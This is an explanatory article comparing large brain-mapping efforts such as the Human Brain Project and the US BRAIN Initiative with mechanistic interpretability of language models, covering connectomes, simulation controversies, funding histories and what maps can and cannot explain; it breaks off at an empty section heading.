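# Large-scale brain mapping projects and what they suggest for mapping large AI models

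## What it means to map a brain or a language model

Brain mapping is the branch of neuroscience that records which cells a nervous system contains, how they connect, and what they do while an animal senses and acts. For most of the field's history, each laboratory studied a few cells or one small region at a time. Since 2013, governments and private institutes have spent billions of dollars on projects that aim to cover a whole brain, or every cell in a piece of one. AI researchers have since begun trying something similar with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because even the companies that build them cannot explain in much detail how they work. In both fields, people disagree about how much a complete map would explain.

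### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signals along its axon, a fibre that can run for centimetres. A synapse is the contact where one neuron passes a signal to another. Many neurons connect with thousands of others, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds*, an essay on mapping brain wiring. The human brain has around 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*.

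The signal that travels down the axon is a spike, a pulse of voltage lasting about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so most of the information is in their number and timing. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike (an excitatory connection) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Roughly, a neuron adds up its excitatory and inhibitory inputs and spikes when the total is high enough.

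### Three kinds of brain map

A cell-type atlas is a catalogue that sorts a brain's cells into types. Researchers usually measure which genes each cell has switched on and use software to group cells with similar profiles. They can also sort cells by shape, function or connections. In *Connectomes*, a review mostly about the fruit fly, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out that the right number of types depends on the researcher's purpose. A theorist may need only "excitatory" and "inhibitory", while an experimenter wants groups small enough to switch on and off separately.

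A connectome is a wiring diagram of all or part of a nervous system that lists its neurons and the synapses between them. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the finest fibres, so most projects use electron microscopy. Technicians preserve and stain the tissue, set it in resin, cut it into slices about a thousandth the thickness of a hair, and photograph every slice. In a variant of this method, they image the top of a solid block, shave that surface off with a blade, and repeat. In the resulting stack of images, each neuron appears as a small patch that shifts and splits from one image to the next.

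Reconstruction means following those patches through the stack and joining them into whole cells. Software now does most of this, but it sometimes fuses two neurons that touch, or loses a thin fibre and leaves one neuron in two pieces. Proofreading means correcting these errors, mostly by hand. A single false merger can make a neuron appear to have many connections it does not have. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist and co-author of the essay above, described the whole process as a pipeline of 10 or 20 steps in the Knowable Magazine interview *Mapping the brain to understand the mind*. He noted that if each of 20 steps works nine times out of ten, the full pipeline works about one time in eight.

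The first complete connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, covered 302 neurons. Researchers spent about a decade on it, tracing the cells in felt-tip pen on printed images. Software has since made larger maps possible, but mapping a whole human brain is still not feasible. A recent reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human cortex takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and Jain and Lichtman estimate that this volume is a millionth of the brain.

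A connectome also captures a brain at only one moment. It gives the number of synapses between two cells, but that number does not translate directly into how strongly one cell drives the other. Kyllmann and Keesey list other omissions, including the chemicals that change how a whole circuit responds and the rewiring that continues throughout an animal's life.

An activity record shows which neurons were active and when. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so in calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the tissue through a microscope. They can watch thousands of cells at once and see where each one is, but the glow fades slowly and blurs the timing. Neuropixels probes are silicon needles about as thin as a hair, with hundreds of electrical contacts along their length. The contacts pick up the voltage of nearby spikes,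 and software works out which spikes came from the same cell. The timing is accurate to about a millisecond, but the probes record only the neurons beside them and don't show how those neurons are wired.

### The same things in a language model

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Its calculations depend on numbers called parameters, which Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines as the learnable variables that training adjusts. Training runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Programmers don't choose the parameters' values, so they don't know what a given parameter is for. TechSpot, a technology news site, puts the number of parameters in a single modern system at hundreds of billions.

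The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds an adjustment. Most layers have two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part then works on each token separately. The feed-forward parts hold about half of a typical mid-sized model's parameters and attention holds a little under 40 percent, according to a rough breakdown in the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* material. The hidden units inside these layers are the model neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and outputs a single number, called an activation. The whole list of numbers that a layer produces is also called an activation. Activations change with each prompt, while parameters stay fixed after training.

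A language model resembles a brain only loosely. A model neuron has no spikes or chemistry, and it shares little with a biological neuron beyond the idea of summing weighted inputs. The more important practical difference is access. Anyone who has a model's files already has every parameter, and can save every activation on any prompt they run, without staining, slicing or proofreading anything. The equivalents of the wiring diagram and the activity record are therefore easy to get, but researchers still lack the equivalent of a parts list.

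Many model neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead of treating each neuron as a separate part to map. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as the text being in French. A direction is a particular pattern of activation across many model neurons, in fixed proportions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping these patterns. The overlap makes features hard to tell apart when many are present at once, but it does little harm because any one passage has only a few of all the properties that text can have.

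If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to separate the overlapping patterns. One way to do this is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. That list, the feature dictionary, is the closest thing a language model has to a cell-type atlas. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as the attempt to understand the computational mechanisms beneath a network's capabilities. That goes further than listing parts, and researchers use newer tools such as transcoders and attribution graphs to try to show how features affect one another.

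### Four things a map might support

Suppose that someone who has never learned arithmetic opens up a pocket calculator. They draw every transistor and connection, and log every voltage while a friend presses the keys. They now have a complete description of the parts, but they still do not know that the calculator multiplies, let alone how.

They could use the logs for held-out prediction, which means testing a model's or map's predictions on data that wasn't used to build it. They would fit a statistical model to half of the recorded key presses and check whether it predicts the display correctly for the other half. The model might predict very well without their knowing why.

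They might also gain control by intervention, which means changing a part of the system to see what changes downstream. Suppose they find that cutting a certain connection always blanks the last digit. They can now produce that effect at will, again without knowing what the digits mean.

An explanation would state how the calculator computes its answers: it stores numbers as strings of digits, multiplies by repeated addition, and drops any digits that don't fit in eight places. Dropping digits is why 1 ÷ 3 × 3 comes to 0.9999999 on many cheap calculators. Someone with the explanation could have predicted this result and could say how to change the machine to avoid it. One can therefore check an explanation by testing whether it yields new predictions and interventions that work. However, people can also make good predictions or find working interventions without an explanation.

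Decoding means predicting a variable, such as an animal's choice, from recorded activity. People often read too much into it. Decoding shows that a signal contains information about the variable, but it takes an intervention to show that the system uses that information. On the calculator's display, for example, an 8 lights seven segments and a 1 lights two, so an observer could guess the digit from the battery current far better than chance. But the chip doesn't use variations in the current to do its arithmetic.

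Jain and Lichtman propose to redefine "understanding" a neural circuit as the ability to simulate its activity, predict what happens when someone silences cells or cuts connections, and generate artificial wiring diagrams that pass for real ones. They argue that evolution leaves behind layers of accidents and patches that a simple, human-readable model may never capture. They may be right about brains, but under their definition a simulator as opaque as the brain itself would count as understanding, even if it brought nobody closer to knowing how the circuit works. Lichtman was more modest in the Knowable interview, where he doubted that neuroscientists would soon be able to "explain it or command it" but thought that they would be able to describe it.

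### Data first or question first

A data-first strategy collects a comprehensive dataset before anyone decides which question or theory it will test. A question-driven strategy starts with proposed explanations of a particular function and collects the data needed to decide between them. Most projects mix the two, and disagreements are usually about how much of each to use and about money.

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is a famous precedent for advocates of collecting data first. It cost roughly $3 billion and finished two years early, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US genome institute (NHGRI). The 2003 sequence covered 92 percent of the genome, and a later consortium filled in the rest in 2022. The researchers were not testing a hypothesis, and NHGRI credits the project with showing that such work can be of great value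 to other scientists. NHGRI is not a neutral judge, but critics of big biology also acknowledge the project's value. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg called its successes indisputable in *Hypotheses first* (2010), an article that otherwise argues against the data-first approach.

The term "connectome" was modeled on "genome," according to *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology*. In *Ome sweet ome*, Lichtman and Sanes (2008) observed that the objections to mapping brain wiring closely resembled those the genome project had overcome. The analogy is most useful as a reason to expect surprises. Only about 1 percent of the genome codes for protein, which biologists first thought was what genes were for. *Meeting the brain on its own terms* recalls that mapping the other 99 percent revealed elements that mattered more than anyone had expected, such as distant stretches of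 DNA that regulate genes. A project that collected only the data that theories of the time called for would have missed them. Lichtman takes the same view of the brain, and told Knowable that most current ideas about it are wrong because there has been so little data to correct them.

Weinberg, arguing the other side, asked whether funding one systems-wide project was worth losing 20 or 30 small ones that test hypotheses, given how steadily small projects had produced new ideas. He said that sequencing whole tumour genomes had revealed several new cancer genes but few major insights into how tumours develop. He expected the price of each insight to fall as the technology got cheaper, and sequencing has since become vastly cheaper. His other objection, which does not depend on price, was that biologists' huge diagrams of the signalling molecules inside cells, nicknamed "hairballs", had yielded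 few ideas about why cells behave as they do.

In *What connectomics can learn from genomics*, Chen and Flint (2021), geneticists who are used to big science, support making brain maps and advise asking questions while the mapping goes on. They cite a screen in which researchers altered the activity of more than two thousand groups of neurons in nearly half a million fruit flies and watched what the flies did. The screen identified brain regions involved in courtship, aggression, sleep and other behaviors, but no new mechanism, whereas several studies that combined wiring data with a single question did find one. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it sets one broad survey against a selection of focused studies that worked and does not include those that led nowhere.

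They also doubt that a connectome will spread through a field the way the genome did. Sequencing became cheap enough for a single laboratory to read whole genomes, but a laboratory that has one fly's wiring diagram will soon want a mutant fly's, which requires the same expensive machinery again. The barrier has come down somewhat since 2021, and Kyllmann and Keesey describe both the cost and the technical difficulty as falling, but mammalian brains remain far larger than anything anyone has mapped completely. Each mouse's wiring is also unique, so a single map can't show which of its details hold for other mice.

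The analogy is weaker still for activity. A genome is finite, and so is one animal's connectome. Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* objected that a comprehensive record of brain activity would have no end, because the activity depends on what the animal encounters and does, and the possibilities are unlimited. Anyone with a language model's files can copy its parameters in full, but its activations depend on the prompt, so a record of them would have no end either. Whoever records activity has to choose the tasks or prompts, and that choice already reflects some idea of what is worth finding out.

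## The Human Brain Project: simulating a brain from the bottom up

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a ten-year research programme that the European Union launched in October 2013. Its founder wanted to rebuild a brain cell by cell in a supercomputer, rather than only map one, so that scientists could run experiments on the copy. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, though it produced much else.

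### The promise

In 2005, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), launched the Blue Brain Project, a collaboration with IBM to simulate a column of rat cortex containing about 100,000 neurons. In 2009 he told a TED audience that his mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. He thought the model would lead to concrete treatments for mental disorders, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

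In January 2013 the European Commission chose the HBP as one of two "flagship" research projects, with an announced budget of about €1 billion. Markram said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told the magazine that the HBP might not have won the money without some "ridiculously ambitious goal".

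The consortium promised less in its 2012 statement of purpose, which the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* quotes. The aim was to lay "the technical foundations" for a new kind of computer-based brain research. A project could do that without simulating a human brain, and people later judged the HBP very differently depending on which promise they had in mind.

The budget was also less certain than it sounded. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), written by two neuroscientists who had joined the project early on, explained that only about €430 million of Commission money would go to the core team. Most of the rest depended on scientists around Europe winning grants from other funders and bringing that money to the project.

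### How to build a block of cortex

In a bottom-up simulation, researchers model individual cells, connect them, and then observe what the whole network does. The most detailed example from this period was Blue Brain's model of a block of cortex from a two-week-old rat, described in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015). The block was a little under a third of a cubic millimetre, in the area that handles touch from the hind limb.

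They began with recordings, made over the years, from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these neurons, 2,052 had stained clearly enough to sort by shape into 55 types. They traced 1,009 of them to make three-dimensional models. They also injected current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns. Combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 kinds of neuron. Separate measurements supplied the thickness of each layer of cortex, the density of cells, and the proportion of excitatory to inhibitory neurons.

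Software then repaired branches that the slicing had cut off, made slightly varied copies of the traced cells, and filled the block with about 31,000 of them in the measured proportions. Each simulated cell needed ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that produce its spikes. Researchers have limited knowledge of how real cells distribute these channels, so an optimisation program searched for amounts that made each simulated cell fire like the recorded ones.

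The team had no connectome of the block, so it generated the wiring by rule. The software found every place where an axon came close enough to a dendrite for a synapse to be possible, which gave more than 600 million candidates. It then deleted candidates until the rest matched measurements of how densely synapses sit along axons and how many usually join a connected pair of cells. About 37 million synapses remained, in 8 million connections. They are statistically plausible, but none reproduces a synapse observed in a real rat.

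The synapses also needed strengths. The 55 shapes of neuron could form 1,941 types of connection, and nobody had measured the strength of the vast majority. Markram and colleagues averaged the measured values within broad classes, such as excitatory cells connecting to other excitatory cells, and applied those averages to the unmeasured types. They checked the result against ten types of connection they had not used to set the averages. The correlation between simulated and measured responses was 0.6, so the rule accounted for a little over a third of the variation.

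### What the simulated tissue did

The simulation's best result concerned calcium, which affects how readily synapses release their chemicals. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with more calcium than a living brain has. At that level, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts about once a second, much as neurons in real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium, the simulated neurons fired irregularly and without coordination. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. This was a held-out prediction, because the simulation came first and the experiment could have turned out differently.

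Markram and colleagues also compared the model with published recordings from living animals. After a simulated flick of a whisker, most cells that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first, as another group had found in anaesthetised rats. Some simulated neurons fired in step with the whole population ("choristers") and others fired independently of it ("soloists"). Real cortex has both, though the model seemed to have too many choristers. The simulation also reproduced precisely timed groups of three spikes, and a tendency for inhibition to cancel out excitation that many neurons receive at once.

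The paper's summary states that the simulations matched experiments "without parameter tuning". This is true of the comparisons with living animals, for which the team kept the model's original parameters. Earlier, however, the team had raised published synapse strengths two- or threefold until the simulated responses matched recorded ones, reasoning that the usual measurements are too low.

The results also depended on the calcium level. For every comparison with living animals, the team ran the simulation near the point where the network switches between synchronised and irregular firing. The spike triplets appeared at a calcium concentration of 1.25 millimolar but disappeared at 1.0. According to the paper, the normal range in a living brain is 0.9 to 1.1, and levels of 1.2 to 1.3 occur as an animal falls asleep.

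The simulation also left out much of the biology. Neurons outside the block would form about 80 percent of the synapses within it, but the simulation included only a small part of that input, from the thalamus, a relay for the senses. A steady current injected into each cell helped keep the network active. The model had no synaptic plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that accompany learning, so the simulated tissue couldn't learn. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as the block.

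### The revolt of 2014

The project was in trouble well before this paper came out. In spring 2014, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee announced plans to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide, from the next phase. A network of 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, as Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported that day. *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) endorsed a large collective investment in understanding the brain but called the HBP divisive. The signatories pledged to stay out of the partner projects, which were meant to supply about half the funding. By September, more than 750 people had signed.

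In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Portugal who helped draft the letter, called the HBP a narrow computing project without a realistic plan for understanding brain function. He told Discover magazine that he objected to the salesmanship around the project, but that building databases and simulating parts of the brain was a perfectly reasonable, if unambitious, idea that many laboratories had been working on for years.

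The HBP replied that the letter saddened its members and divided a field they were trying to unite, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The HBP also invited the signatories to discuss their concerns directly with its scientists.

The EU then set up a committee of independent specialists to review the project's management and revise its scientific objectives. The committee recommended that the HBP state its goals more precisely and make cognitive and systems neuroscience central to its research again. In February 2015, the directors voted to abolish the executive committee, which Markram and two colleagues had run, and replace it with a larger group. Years later, Markram's explanation was that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

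Under its new leadership, the project concentrated on shared tools. In 2016 it launched six computing platforms for areas such as brain simulation, data analysis and robotics. Whole-brain simulation became a more distant goal. In its 2023 final report, the project described large-scale, detailed simulation as the "original aim" and presented better access to supercomputers as a step towards it.

### Unmeasured parameters and untested functions

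The dispute over management was also about method. Frégnac and Laurent wrote in their *Nature* article that large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and researchers use them to test precise hypotheses. They thought the HBP lacked both the data and the hypotheses.

The project lacked, among other data, a connectome detailed enough to guide its simulations. When modellers have to guess thousands of unknown values, many different sets of guesses can produce the same overall behaviour, just as 3 + 7 and 4 + 6 both make 10. A simulation may then match the recordings for the wrong reasons. Viktor Jirsa, one of the HBP's lead scientists, conceded this to Upworthy Science, calling it the "parameter explosion" and saying it had always been the major challenge. He compared it to Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases, which both disturb movement by affecting the same part of the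 brain but have different underlying mechanisms.

The lack of a hypothesis is harder to fix with more measurements. An engineer who simulates a bridge knows it has to carry traffic and can check whether the simulated bridge falls down. The HBP had no comparable test for a piece of cortex, because nobody had specified what the piece was supposed to compute. The comparisons in the 2015 paper mostly tested whether simulated cells fired in the same patterns as real ones. Markram and colleagues came closer to testing function by checking whether single simulated neurons could distinguish two inputs arriving at different places. Many could when the inputs were 150 micrometres apart. But they said experiments had not been able to address this question, so they had no animal data that could prove the simulation wrong.

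Defenders of the method reply that measurements constrain one another, so a modeller needs far fewer of them than the number of unknowns suggests. The best example in the 2015 paper is cell density. Earlier studies had reported 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, but the reconstruction indicated that this was too few to account for the number of synapses. The team counted again and found about 109,000. On this view, a simulation is useful because it shows where the data or the rules must be wrong, even if it never explains what the tissue is for.

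They also think that simpler models leave out things that matter. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes an earlier model of 3,560 neurons that produced several brain rhythms and epileptic bursts. The model could not describe other kinds of network behaviour, partly because it omitted many cell types and synaptic plasticity, and its makers wanted more detail. Markram and colleagues similarly complained that models that abstract away the biology had not explained why cortex has so many kinds of neuron, or why their synapses sit where they do.

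The density example shows that the method can catch mistakes. But on explanation, the 2015 results support the critics more. Markram and colleagues were surprised that a model of immature rat cortex reproduced findings from adult animals, from other regions of cortex and sometimes from other species. They concluded that the findings must reflect fundamental properties of cortical circuits. If so, much of the detail about this particular patch of rat cortex may not have been needed to reproduce them. A theoretical model from 2010 had already shown that inhibition could cancel out shared excitation. The detailed simulation usefully confirmed that this can happen in something much more like real tissue, but the idea came from the simpler model.

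Supporters also pointed out that biologists had once criticised the Human Genome Project. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological obstacles. The distinction is fair, because everyone could agree on what a finished sequence would look like, but there was no such agreement about a finished brain simulation.

### What the money produced

The HBP received €607 million over its lifetime, of which €406 million came from the EU. The EU therefore contributed close to the core funding that Frégnac and Laurent had described, and most of the shortfall from the announced €1 billion was money that partners were supposed to find. According to the project's final report, its more than 500 researchers produced 3,137 publications, including 2,252 journal articles.

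The project's best-known scientific product is an atlas of the human brain, built from post-mortem tissue, with maps of about 200 areas. The atlas describes how anatomy varies between people and how it relates to genes, connections and function. While making it, researchers identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. They also combined it with the Allen Institute's gene-expression atlas and linked depression-related changes in gene expression to changes in part of the frontal cortex. Findings like these help other scientists decide where to look, but they don't explain how the tissue works.

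EBRAINS, the project's online platform, offers the atlas along with datasets, simulation software and access to supercomputers. It had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions by September 2023. The HBP also developed two families of neuromorphic computers, whose brain-inspired circuits are meant to use less energy. A spin-off company is selling one of them, SpiNNaker2, and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

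The project's most testable predictions come from its clinical work. Jirsa's group fits a model of the brain to scans of an individual patient with epilepsy and uses it to estimate where seizures begin, so that surgeons can decide what to remove. Surgeons can then see whether the seizures stop. The EPINOV trial, which started in 2019, recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether using these models improves the success rate of surgery. The models represent the brain as a network of regions and don't simulate every neuron. Lucy Xiaolu Wang, an economist who studies the HBP, cautioned in 2023 that it was too early to draw a clear link between the project's work and patient care.

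In 2024 the Commission released an assessment of the HBP's ten years by a panel of independent experts. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, the panel concluded that the project had made major contributions and had transformed several fields of brain research and technology, but saw only "the potential" for a similar effect on brain health. EBRAINS had an interest in choosing flattering passages, but even in those, the panel credits the project with atlases, tools, medical models and a new research community, not with simulating a human brain.

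Other scientists were less impressed by the same list. Frégnac told Scientific American that the output was "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left the project after signing the 2014 letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and did not see one. David Hansel, a Paris neuroscientist who was never a member, blamed the project's lack of a list of reasonable questions to answer. People inside the project conceded some of this. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from 2016, said that the six platforms were "rather independent" at first, and Jirsa said in 2023 that the robotics group still had no link to the more clinical group.

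### EBRAINS and Blue Brain since 2023

EBRAINS nearly ran short of money as the HBP was ending. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it going, then reopened the call in June after negotiations. The platform has continued through EBRAINS 2.0, a follow-on project that runs from 2024 to 2026 and is meant to make it a permanent service.

Blue Brain's researchers have kept building models of parts of the brain. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to CA1, part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In January 2026, many of the people behind the 2015 reconstruction published a new model of cortex in two parts. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues,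 2026) covers its structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers its physiology and the experiments the researchers ran on it. Markram is an author of all three papers.

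## The BRAIN Initiative: paying for tools before answers

The BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) is a research programme that the US government announced in April 2013, three months after the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project. The Europeans had commissioned one central product, while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave grants to many competing laboratories, largely to build better instruments for recording, mapping and altering brain activity. Scientists elsewhere could then use those instruments to study their own questions.

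### Every spike from every neuron

The initiative grew out of a proposal nearly as ambitious as Markram's. In *Neural Circuit Mapping Project*, Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues (2012) set the goal of "recording every spike from every neuron in a neural circuit", and ultimately in a whole brain at once. The same group argued in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012) that a circuit's function emerges from the coordinated activity of many neurons. If so, recording a few cells at a time may not reveal that function.

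They also hoped to work out the wiring from the recordings. If neuron B nearly always spikes a few milliseconds after neuron A, then A may be driving B. But a third cell that drives A and then, slightly later, B would produce the same pattern. Recording every neuron would at least reveal the third cell.

The timetable was more modest than the goal. In *The Brain Activity Map*, Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2013) expected researchers to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many by year 10. By year 15, they expected researchers to observe a million, or about one in 86,000 of the neurons in a human brain.

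### Seven priorities instead of one

In April 2013 Francis Collins, then director of NIH, asked a working group to turn the announcement into a scientific plan. The 15-member group published *BRAIN 2025* in June 2014. Recording the brain in action was only one of the new plan's seven priorities. The BRAIN Initiative's page *National Institutes of Health* lists the others: cataloguing cell types, mapping circuits at several scales, linking activity to behaviour, developing theory and data analysis, advancing human neuroscience, and combining all these approaches to understand how the brain works.

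Members of the working group reasoned in *The BRAIN Initiative* that researchers could already study single genes, synapses and neurons in fine detail, or image large brain areas coarsely, but had few ways to study the circuits of thousands or millions of neurons in between. Cornelia Bargmann, who presented the plan to NIH's advisers, said this level was "where most cognition occurs", according to Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed*. The plan devoted the first five years mainly to technology and the next five to discovery. It put the cost at $4.5 billion over 12 years, according to R&D World's *NIH Embraces Bold Vision for BRAIN Initiative* (2014).

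Ten NIH institutes and centres run the programme together, and outside scientists review the applications. In the initiative's fifth year, NIH announced more than 100 new awards totalling $169 million, an average of less than $1.7 million each. NIH could fund two laboratories to try rival methods for the same task without knowing in advance which would work.

### What the tools made possible

Some of the most useful tools let researchers target one type of cell at a time. To make one, researchers remove the genes a virus needs to multiply, then add a gene of their choice and a stretch of DNA that switches that gene on only in certain cells. The gene might make those cells glow when they are active, or let researchers silence them with light. A cell-type atlas can show that a type exists, but researchers need something like these viruses to test what it does. NIH now supports a large programme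 to develop them, the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access.

Other grantees worked on sensors made of proteins that light up in the presence of a particular chemical signal. These sensors let researchers watch some of the chemistry that a connectome leaves out. Addgene, a nonprofit repository, distributes the DNA for many such tools, so laboratories that didn't help invent them can still use them.

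Weizhe Hong, a neurobiologist at UCLA, gave two medical examples in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding* (2024): gene therapy that uses targeted viruses, and the speech neuroprosthesis, a device for people who have lost the ability to speak. Electrodes pick up brain activity while the person tries to talk, and software trained on earlier attempts turns the activity into words. This practical use of decoding has to work on sentences that weren't in the software's training data, but it doesn't explain how the brain composes them.

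Since 2017 the initiative has also funded eight data archives, which now hold nearly 14 petabytes, according to the *BRAIN Initiative* page on data archives from NIMH, NIH's mental health institute. Each archive specialises in certain kinds of data, such as microscope images or electrical recordings. This suits the laboratories that deposit data, but makes it harder to combine data on a cell's genes, wiring and activity.

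### Goals met, missed and rewritten

The number of neurons researchers can record at once has kept up with the 2013 timetable. By the initiative's tenth year, electrodes and imaging platforms could monitor thousands of neurons, and in the best cases perhaps millions. But the largest counts come from calcium imaging, which times spikes less precisely than electrodes do. Nobody has recorded every spike from every neuron in a mammal's brain, and *BRAIN 2025* had already dropped that as the aim.

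The cell-type priority had the most clearly defined endpoint. NIH launched a cell census in 2017 and planned to spend $250 million on it over five years, which made it the initiative's largest project at the time, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*. Work on mapping the brain's wiring is less advanced, and NIH is still funding BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme to develop ways of mapping a whole mouse brain.

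The discovery phase is harder to judge. On the 2014 schedule, it should have been well under way by 2024. That November, Hong said the field was at "a critical point" where it could use the new resources "to make amazing discoveries". His co-author Cory Miller compared that year's budget cuts to "tripping just before home base". Both were lobbying for money, so they had reason to stress how much was still to come. Even so, it is telling that they cited tools, treatments and future discoveries rather than an explanation of how some circuit works.

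Meanwhile, the stated aims moved closer to medicine. NIH had always promised to study the brain "in health and disease", but the 2019 successor to *BRAIN 2025* was titled *From Cells to Circuits, Toward Cures*, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas* page.

### A budget that rose and fell

Congress has funded the initiative through base funding, which it sets each year, and through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed a different amount in advance for each year from 2017 to 2026. The table shows both in millions of dollars. Figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience (SfN) newsletter *February 2026* (2026). Years are US fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year.

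| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023, the initiative's best-funded year, the Cures Act payment rose by $298 million, and Congress used the increase to cut base funding by $238 million. When the payment fell in 2024, as scheduled by law, Congress did not restore the base, and total funding dropped by about 40 percent. *BRAIN 2025* had recommended $500 million a year for the second half of the plan. The budget exceeded that in 2022 and 2023 and has been below it since.

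The initiative's budget grew by about a third in 2026, almost entirely because of a last scheduled rise in Cures Act money. The increase may not have funded a third more research, because NIH has been paying the full multi-year cost of more grants in their first year, which leaves less money for others. This practice contributed to a 37 percent fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* (2026).

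Cures Act funding ended with fiscal 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026), 150 organisations asked Congress in spring 2026 for $468 million for fiscal 2027. That is double the 2026 base funding of $234 million. If Congress only repeats that base, the initiative will have about a third of its 2023 budget.

Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026 without a final budget. The House bill would give NIH $100 million more than in 2026, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). That increase is about half of what BRAIN alone could lose. House Appropriations Committee Democrats confirm that the bill contains no direct Cures Act money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 16 November. It proposes $49 billion for NIH, about $1.7 billion more than the House bill, according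 to WWNR's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and negotiations were still under way in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### The new roadmap

In November 2025, while all this was unsettled, the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025) published a roadmap for the next decade. It has four "innovation domains": linking the databases, developing treatments that target particular circuits, applying findings and tools from animals to humans, and NeuroAI, which uses AI to study circuits and findings about circuits to improve AI.

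John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative's central office, surveyed about 100 people who work for the initiative, asked them to "dream big", and then showed the results to outside researchers. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, noticed that this differed from the two earlier plans, whose working groups were chaired by outside neuroscientists. He told The Transmitter that the new document was thoughtful and scientifically reasonable but vague about how the initiative would reach its goals: "It doesn't give you something to argue with" (*BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding*). He also doubted that the initiative could add much to NeuroAI, given how much industry already spends there.

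Joshua Sanes, the Harvard neurobiologist who wrote *Ome sweet ome* with Lichtman, liked the part about humans best and expected human studies to be the most exciting area of basic neuroscience over the next decade. His doubts were about politics. The Trump administration had just removed one of the initiative's two co-leaders from his post as an institute director, and the other institute had been under an acting director since June 2024. Sanes guessed that if this continued, the goals "would not be accomplished in the United States in the next 10 years".

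### One central project or many grants

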